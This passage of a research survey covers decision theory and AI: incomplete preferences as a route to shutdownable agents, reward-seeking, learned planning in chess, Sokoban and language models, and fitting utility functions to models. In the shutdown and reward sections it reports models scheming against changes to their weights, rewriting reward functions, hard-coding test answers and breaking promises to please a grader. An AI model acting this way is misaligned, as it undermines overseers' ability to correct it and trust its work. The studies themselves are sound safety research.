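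They presented the argument as a sketch and listed its weak points. The members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, and they also need to agree on the probabilities of future offers. Once the members start to value a pizza for what they might later exchange it for, its value changes as the time left for trading runs out.

### Planning without completing

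The gain in the table is real even for an agent that contains no committee. Both utility functions rank the plan of accepting either offer above the plan of refusing either, so the agent's own preferences over lotteries favour accepting. But the agent can follow that plan without signing a contract or changing its preferences.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into a set of theorems. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, then avoids any remaining plan that was worse than an alternative available earlier. In the pizza example, this excludes the plan of refusing both offers and leaves the other three. Thornley's simpler rule would not exclude that plan, unless plans count as options, because an agent that keeps its mushroom pizza has not turned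 down anything better.

Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, if its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The proofs allow for chance events and cover both agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that predict their own later choices and work backwards from them. For agents that make new plans, the proofs require that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent will do after it. These results refute the claim that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

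Critics replied that the agent completes its preferences anyway. An agent that settles on accepting either offer behaves exactly like one that maximises the average of the two columns. The two remaining plans also maximise weighted averages, with most of the weight on one column. In this debate, "trammelling" means that an agent's past choices push it towards behaving as if its preferences were complete. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens as soon as the agent picks a plan.

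Petersen's answer distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. If a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can then predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. Petersen also proved limits on trammelling for agents that face choices they had never imagined. No trammelling occurs unless new options appear, and when they do, the number of options the agent cannot compare with each other limits how much can occur.

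The critics are right that someone who watches one agent carry out one plan can fit a utility function to the agent's behaviour. The gap in the agent's preferences shows up when copies of it are compared. One copy may accept either offer while another accepts only the anchovy, and slightly improving one of these plans need not make all the copies choose it.

The dispute has practical consequences because *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain both useful and willing to be shut down. An agent with a gap between shutting down early and shutting down late has no reason to give anything up to change which of the two happens. But if it may pick any plan that is not dominated, it might still pick one that disables the shutdown button, so it needs a further rule for choosing among those plans. Wentworth and Lorell thought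 that their argument ruled out using incomplete preferences for safety unless someone could find a way around it. Petersen's theorems provide a way around the part about dominated strategies. Critics can still say that for any capable agent with gaps, one could build a similar agent with complete preferences that is as capable and often simpler. These theorems don't address whether training tends to find the simpler agent, which is an empirical question.

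### Other stable kinds of mind

Anna Salamon put the issue more broadly in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, an essay that LessWrong users were discussing by January 2025. She defines a VNM-agent as one with a fixed utility function that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is much more than the theorem requires.

Salamon started from the fact that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One explanation is that any sufficiently intelligent mind would behave this way. Another is that the models are imitating what people have written about AI, and might have behaved differently if people had made different predictions. The models might also be developing into something else that resembles a VNM-agent only in some situations, as a small patch of a sphere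 looks flat.

Salamon guessed that there are several simple mathematical patterns for a mind, each of which reinforces itself for a while in those that adopt it. People who believe they should maximise expected utility may get better at it, and the same may be true of other ideals. Salamon wanted a proof that patterns other than expected utility maximisation can be stable, but had only one possible example, an economy.

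An economy has no fixed utility function, because its members gain and lose money and influence. It can also violate independence. Suppose a flood becomes possible, and those who fear it most spend their money on preparations. If the flood does not come, they have less influence than they would have had, so the risk alone has changed what the economy produces. Yet economies become more effective over time. Salamon admitted not knowing how an economy could protect itself against thieves or invading armies, but also did not know how a VNM-agent could stop new goals from taking over parts of its hardware.

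One commenter replied that, other things being equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will affect it more than an agent that also has other concerns. Salamon was not sure that single-minded agents would therefore prevail, because such an agent might best serve its goal by creating agents that do not share it. For example, a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics may need results from many other branches, and supervising researchers takes resources. It might do better to create researchers who are curious about mathematics in general and let them work unsupervised.

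## Whether trained networks search for the best outcome, 2019–2026

Training scores a network on its outputs, so a high score does not show how the network produces them. The network may compare possible outcomes and pick the best, or it may have learned rules that work well without any such comparison. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these cases by defining an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training program is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, but the network it finds may not be one. Similarly, a bottle cap performs no search, even though a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in.

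If training does produce an optimiser, its objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until the network enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

On this definition, behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that even a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Shah's twitching robot is a similar case. They assumed that internal search would lead to coherent objectives, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. One of their main examples, the program TreeQN, searched because its designers had built it to. Researchers have since looked for networks that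 learned to search by themselves.

### Reward and learned goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued against the common expectation that a network trained by reinforcement learning will end up pursuing reward. In the algorithms Turner discussed, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as those for recognising rubbish and grasping it. This works even if the robot neither represents the button nor wants it pressed. Turner accepted that training selects for high reward, but replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish in the bin. The network therefore does not inherit the reward function as its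 utility function.

Turner defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent may not be an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, because it need not search for anything or represent reward.

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* records an objection to this argument by the writer gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a later review, Turner withdrew the claim that a network would acquire other goals before it could know about reward. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it from the start. Turner still predicted that ordinary training would not produce reward optimisers, and cited an experiment in which Anthropic's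 Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers to a test into their code, but Turner counts this as exploiting a badly specified task, which a model can do without valuing the reward signal.

The prediction is hard to test because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that pursues what the developers intended will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader by training them on documents about what it rewards. In one test, the model had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave its task unfinished. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader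 rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. The tendency to side with the grader generally grew during reinforcement learning.

This result weakens Turner's forecast, since the model usually gave up the task when it believed that honesty would earn the reward. It does not refute the forecast as Turner stated it, because that would require a model to interfere with the reward signal itself. A model might also treat the grader's preferences as evidence of what its developers want. A learned habit of siding with graders could produce the same percentages as a search for the most rewarding action, although the model often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning.

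### Strong chess without a search program

Chess is a useful test because programmers know how to write a search for it. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, searches through sequences of future moves, and AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero do so with a neural network guiding the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without a search program. They took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish to produce about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. To play, it evaluates every legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

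The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses the word "master" instead of "grandmaster" because of this gap. On 10,000 puzzles that required the whole winning sequence, the network solved 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network could have memorised few of them.

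This player fits the process claim very well in one respect, because it literally maximises an expected value, though only over a single move and without a plan. For each move, the network assigns probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chances. The program averages these into an expected value and picks the move with the highest. In one game against a person, a much smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, because the first moves of both lines fell into the top range. A player of this kind might switch to another winning line on the next turn, and so draw a game it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that consults Stockfish in such positions.

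They also trained small networks to name a move without comparing any values. These solved 66% of a smaller set of puzzles, against 83% for networks of the same size that compared moves. Much of the difference seems to come from the move-naming networks having fewer training examples. So good chess does not require even comparing the values of the available moves. The network could still be searching internally, because "without search" describes only the program around it.

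### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that guides Leela's search, with the search program switched off. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

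Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. They used a technique called activation patching, which involved making a small change to each position, running the network on the changed board, and copying the internal values for one square into a run on the original board. If this spoils the answer, the answer depended on information stored at that square. Copying the values for the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A similar effect from unrelated squares would have counted against look-ahead.

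They also found a component that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, to predict the player's next move. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the moves by itself.

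The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that the network solves, and covers a single line of play in each. A search compares alternatives, so looking ahead along one line does not count as one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

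Even where look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Patching and probes showed that look-ahead was operating normally in these puzzles. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

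The network separately estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. Looking ahead and estimating winning chances therefore does not guarantee that the network plays the move it rates best. These errors did not come from the training objective, which would have put about 93% of the weight on the correct move.

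### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban without a built-in model of the game or a planning program. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

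Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Probes given the network's internal values did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the probes were not just computing the plan themselves.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the player or for a box. The network normally takes the short route. They used the directions the probes had learned to alter its internal values, marking the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The table gives the share of levels the network then solved by the long route, with random alterations of similar size for comparison.

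| Layer altered | Player's route: learned directions | Player's route: random | Box's route: learned directions | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

If random alterations had worked as well, the plans would have been by-products. The first-layer result for boxes is the least convincing because the random results varied widely.

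The plans also became more accurate when the network had to stand still for five steps before moving, which a fixed set of habits would give no reason to expect. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists of examples in which the network drops a blocked route for a longer one. Still, of these findings, this one comes closest to showing an optimiser in Hubinger's sense. The probes read routes but not a score for each route, so the explicit objective remains to be found.

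### What competence implies about an agent's model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about any agent that is good enough at many tasks, whatever its design. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and a fixed probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent sees the state, receives a goal, and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

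|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with probability 0.5, a perfect agent at depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. An agent that is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as the best possible agent needs depth 101 for the same accuracy.

The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and checking which side it pursues. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The robot must bring about either "at most six of ten pushes open the door" or "more than six", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot picks "more than six", which has a 65% chance. If the dividing number is seven, it picks "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. The switch between six and seven shows that each push has about a 70% chance of opening the door. Savage found a person's probabilities in much the same way, by comparing bets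 on an election with bets on coin tosses.

| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Preferences between lotteries | Preferences between acts | Actions taken for each assigned goal |
| Premise | Preferences satisfy the axioms | Preferences satisfy Savage's axioms | The agent succeeds at many multi-step goals |
| Conclusion | Utilities that fit the preferences | Utilities and probabilities that fit the preferences | Approximate true probabilities of each action's results |

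Savage's theorem derives a person's probabilities from consistent preferences, but a consistent person can be wrong about everything, and the derived probabilities will then be wrong too. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in its actual environment, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the real ones. They do not need completeness or independence. But their theorem cannot be used to learn what an agent wants, because the observer supplies the goals. Levine remarks that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, and the theorem would recover the same model of the environment in either case.

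The goals must also take more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only goals that its next action must achieve, one can infer nothing about the probabilities, even from a perfect policy. Real agents may also violate the premise by failing completely at some goals. Agents in a small test environment did so, yet a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The 2025 proof covers only agents that see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove that restriction.

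A model can be recoverable from an agent's policy without the agent using it. Richens and colleagues write that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". A table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract the door's 70% from it, or coffee's utility of 0.6 from the clerk's table of drinks, though neither table calculates anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term "world model" so ambiguous that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

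For realistic tasks such a table would be far too large to store, so a network that succeeds at many long tasks probably calculates with something more compact. This is a good argument, but it depends on storage limits, which are not among the theorem's premises. To show that a network uses an internal model, researchers have to alter that model and check that the network's actions change to match, as Bush and colleagues did with plans.

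### Planning in language models

The distinction between information a network contains and information it uses also appears in language models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models that write rhyming couplets choose the rhyme before they begin the second line. In three families of models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), probes could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, more clearly in larger models. That result alone would suggest that all of the models planned the rhyme, but activation patching at the same point had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept referring back to the first line's rhyme word while they wrote the second line.

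*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar case. Probes had some success, in certain models, at predicting which animal the model would name in its next sentence, but altering the features they found changed the animal to the intended one less than 10% of the time. The paper describes planning as unlikely here, though it allows that the plan might be spread over features that were not altered.

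*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model moving through a grid towards a goal. Probes of the model's internal activations found a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. As the model reasoned, its activations held less information about the layout and more about the next move. The study recommends combining such probes with behavioural tests, because no established method yet exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

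## Utility functions fitted to language models, 2025–2026

Researchers can ask a language model as many questions about its preferences as they like. Mosteller and Nogee needed months of poker dice games to draw utility curves for 14 men, but a computer program can now do the same kind of fitting with a list of options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to 23 language models, 18 with published weights and 5 proprietary. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems and that this coherence increases with model size.

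### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they repeated it with the options swapped. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes whose utilities seemed close.

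Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers used Thurstone's idea, as Mosteller and Nogee had. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next and follows a normal distribution, with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If two means are 1 apart and each variance is ½, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. A program finds the means and variances that best fit the answers, and the researchers then used them to predict comparisons they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

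They also checked triples of outcomes for cycles like the pizza buyer's. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. This is good evidence that a utility function can represent a large model's preferences, since one ranking accounts for nearly all of its choices among these outcomes. But ranking sure outcomes requires only an ordinal index of the kind Pareto used.

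Some of the more striking claims depend on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. For goods that come in quantities, such as lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithm like Bernoulli's, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, and calculated how much of one good was worth as much as another. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, a tenfold ratio means only that their curves differ in height by 2.3a. When a model's preferences depend little on quantity, a is small, so a slight preference between countries produces a large exchange rate.

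### Lotteries, free answers and activations

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average of the prizes' utilities. The difference shrank as models became more capable, both for these lotteries and for events without stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election came close to an average over the individual candidates. For such events, the size of the difference had a correlation of −0.68 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

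A model could satisfy every axiom and still fail this test. The spacing of the fitted utilities comes from how consistently the model chooses, while the spacing in the theorem comes from choices between lotteries, and the two can differ. Where they agree, they give a second measurement of utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern lacked. But a small average difference between the fitted and expected utilities of lotteries does not show that a model satisfies independence. Allais's two choices depend on a single percentage point of probability, and a model could make both, violating independence, while its fitted utilities for lotteries stayed close to their expected utilities on average.

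When choices involve events such as elections, inferring a model's utilities also requires knowing how likely it thinks those events are. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask a model for its probabilities as well as its choices, then look for the disutilities of different errors that best explain the choices. This separates beliefs from utilities if the model acts on the probabilities it reports.

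Mazeika and colleagues next asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and the small Llama-3.1-8B did so 36.6% of the time. The utilities therefore partly predict answers outside the A-or-B format, although these questions were still hypothetical. In 20 two-step scenarios, larger models' utilities for a starting point, such as working hard, were also consistent with their utilities for its likely outcomes, such as a promotion. This consistency disappeared when the researchers made the links unrealistic.

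Finally, they trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the probes' predictions matched the model's choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This is only weak evidence about how the models choose, because a model may not use the information a probe finds. For example, probes also found the upcoming rhyme in several models that did not seem to use it when writing couplets.

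### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a stand-in for completeness and found that larger models chose more decisively. But a model that may answer only A or B cannot report that it has no preference. A person with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also name one if forced to choose.

The order in which options are listed can change a model's choice. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever was listed first, as option A. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated A as an expression of indifference. They found that averaging over the two orders, which counts this case as a 50–50 choice, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

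Indifference could explain this, but so could a preferential gap. Raising the $3,000 to $3,100 could distinguish the two, since only an indifferent model should then choose the money in both orders. The amounts Mazeika and colleagues tried were too far apart for this test, because a large enough improvement to one option can also overcome a preferential gap.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked each of 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where these values conflict. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons.

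The researchers then measured how well each model's stated ranking of the values matched the ranking its decisions implied, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When they forced a choice both about the values and in the dilemmas, the match varied widely between models, and for Llama-3.1-405B the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers about the values but not in the dilemmas. When they allowed neutral answers in both, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

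These changes occurred because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract comparisons, this removed the weakest preferences. In the dilemmas, it removed so many decisions that little remained to rank. The low correlations are therefore poor evidence that the models act against their values. But the experiment does show that a forced choice can produce a complete ranking from a model that often declines to rank when it is free to. Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects ranked bets differently when they chose between them than when they named prices, and similarly, the ranking here depends on which answers the researcher permits. "Depends" is a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy when nobody has described a case, so it does not always indicate a gap in the model's preferences.

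### Why every one-token choice has a utility index

Language models write in tokens, units of text that can be as short as a letter. Before each token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If only A and B have any real chance, and their scores are s(A) and s(B), then

P(A) = exp(s(A)/τ) / (exp(s(A)/τ) + exp(s(B)/τ)),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With scores of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the model answers A with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. Lowering the temperature to ½ raises this to 88%, and near zero the model always answers A.

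Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, proved that this rule is exactly a random-utility model that economists have used since the 1970s. In that model, a person adds an independent random shock to the utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, the formula gives the probability of choosing each option. Mazeika and colleagues' model works the same way, but with normally distributed shocks.

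Every language model therefore has a utility index for every one-token choice. Even a network with random weights has one, so having an index is not evidence of values, just as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot was not evidence of a goal. The scores apply only to the labels in one particular prompt. Suppose, in three separate prompts, tea scores 2 against coffee's 1, coffee scores 2 against milk's 1, and milk scores 2 against tea's 1. The formula describes each answer perfectly, but no single set of utilities for the three drinks fits all three answers.

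An experiment needs to test whether an option keeps its advantage over another when the menu, position or wording changes. The formula also shows how averaging over both positions can hide a failure. Suppose an option's content gives it a score advantage of 1, but the label A gives an advantage of 3. The model chooses this option 98% of the time when it is A and 12% of the time when it is B. The average is 55%, compared with 73% for the content alone. Averaging keeps the two options in the right order, but it makes a clear preference look almost like indifference and hides the fact that the model usually changes its answer when the options swap places.

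Buchanan and Foster avoid the first problem by averaging the differences in score, (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which exactly cancels the label's advantage if that advantage is constant. In an A-or-B prompt that lists A first, the advantage could come from either the letter or its position. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), which draws on 59 model versions, separates the two by varying the order of arbitrary labels such as ZK and RV, and reports preferences for both particular labels and particular positions.

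### Changing the menu and the wording

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on several requirements. They corrected for position before scoring, except when the portfolios were identical.

| Requirement | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
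| Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 (all models) | 1.000 (all models) |
| Avoid cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 (four models) |
| Choose A and B equally often when the portfolios are identical | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins the menu | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

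The first two rows support representing preferences with a single ranking. In the third row, a score of 0.1 means that one letter gets 95% of the choices, and nine of the 12 models scored below that. Because the portfolios were identical, the models had no reason to prefer one over another. The result therefore supports the view that a model can express indifference by sticking to one letter, but it doesn't show that every model that does so is indifferent.

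Economists call the requirement in the last row independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns menus and is separate from the theorem's independence axiom. A score of 0.920 means the odds between the two original portfolios changed by about 17%, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15. The order of the portfolios is therefore much more stable than the strength of the preference, which is a problem for conclusions that depend on the spacing of fitted utilities.

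Within these limits, an expected-utility formula fits the choices well. Buchanan and Foster gave a return of x the utility x − βx², where a positive β means aversion to risk. They estimated a positive β for all 12 models, from about 0.003 to 0.011. A model might have to choose between a portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% and another with 12% and 35%. The riskier one has the higher expected utility only if β is below 0.0044, so by these estimates GPT-4o (0.007) should choose the safer portfolio and Qwen 3 14B (0.003) the riskier one.

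They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choice probabilities that a β of 0.0045 implies, and then estimated a β of 0.00456 from its choices on menus it had not seen. Developers can thus train a model to make choices that fit a chosen utility function, at least for portfolios and when the model answers without reasoning.

Rewording a question affects a model's choices less than suggesting a different purpose does. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside software logs. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly across all these changes. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), by contrast, the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues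 (2026) found that most models split money equally in allocation games, but that hiding the social context shifted their choices. These shifts need not be mistakes, since a treat and a routine purchase are different situations, but a utility function that covers both has to count the situation as part of the outcome.

### Ladders of better and better outcomes

Random triples from 500 outcomes mostly contain easy comparisons, such as between a kayak and an asteroid. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested outcomes that differ by small steps. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable, by changing the amount of one valued feature. They had models compare every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a version to some statement, it should also prefer any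 better version to that statement. The rate at which it chooses the outcome should therefore never fall as the versions improve.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the curves passed this test. The models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97% of the time, so they did recognise the order of the steps. The three highest pass rates were between 76% and 80%, and two of them were for Claude Opus 4.6, with and without reasoning.

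The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole curve. If the six steps of a curve failed independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of the steps passed. The 92% figure is easier to reconcile with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* than the 59.5% figure is. But the test is lenient about flat curves, so a model that always rejected the ladder's outcome, however good it became, would get a perfect score.

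This affects how to interpret the results on reasoning. The table compares the share of curves that never fall with the share in which a statistical test finds a rising trend.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
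| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent but that size does not clearly do so. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. The gain from reasoning is less certain, because reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models but made rising trends rarer in all six, so part of the gain may come from flatter curves.

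The same design could help to find preferential gaps. If a model has a gap between a statement and the middle of a ladder, it should choose the statement and the ladder's outcome about equally often over several steps before it starts to favour the outcome. Researchers would have to look for these plateaus separately, because the test for falls does not detect them.

### Whether the preferences matter outside the questionnaire

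In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, rather than asking only hypothetical questions. The models shared some preferences, such as for technical work over real estate and for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, so the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported also appeared with real tasks.

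Other studies found that preferences did not carry over well from one setting to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment when answering standard questions than when playing strategic games. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent, according to Zhou and Ackerman's summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026).

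Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They fitted utilities for seven models over four sets of outcomes. One set consisted of public policies, and the other three consisted of lives saved, grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Next they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if their text won. The texts came in pairs, one written for an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Other language models judged the texts but were not told which outcome each was written for.

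| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | Clear positive effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could write texts the judges liked better. The judges also responded to the stakes in one case. When a win would fund something harmful, they chose the models' texts over texts written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

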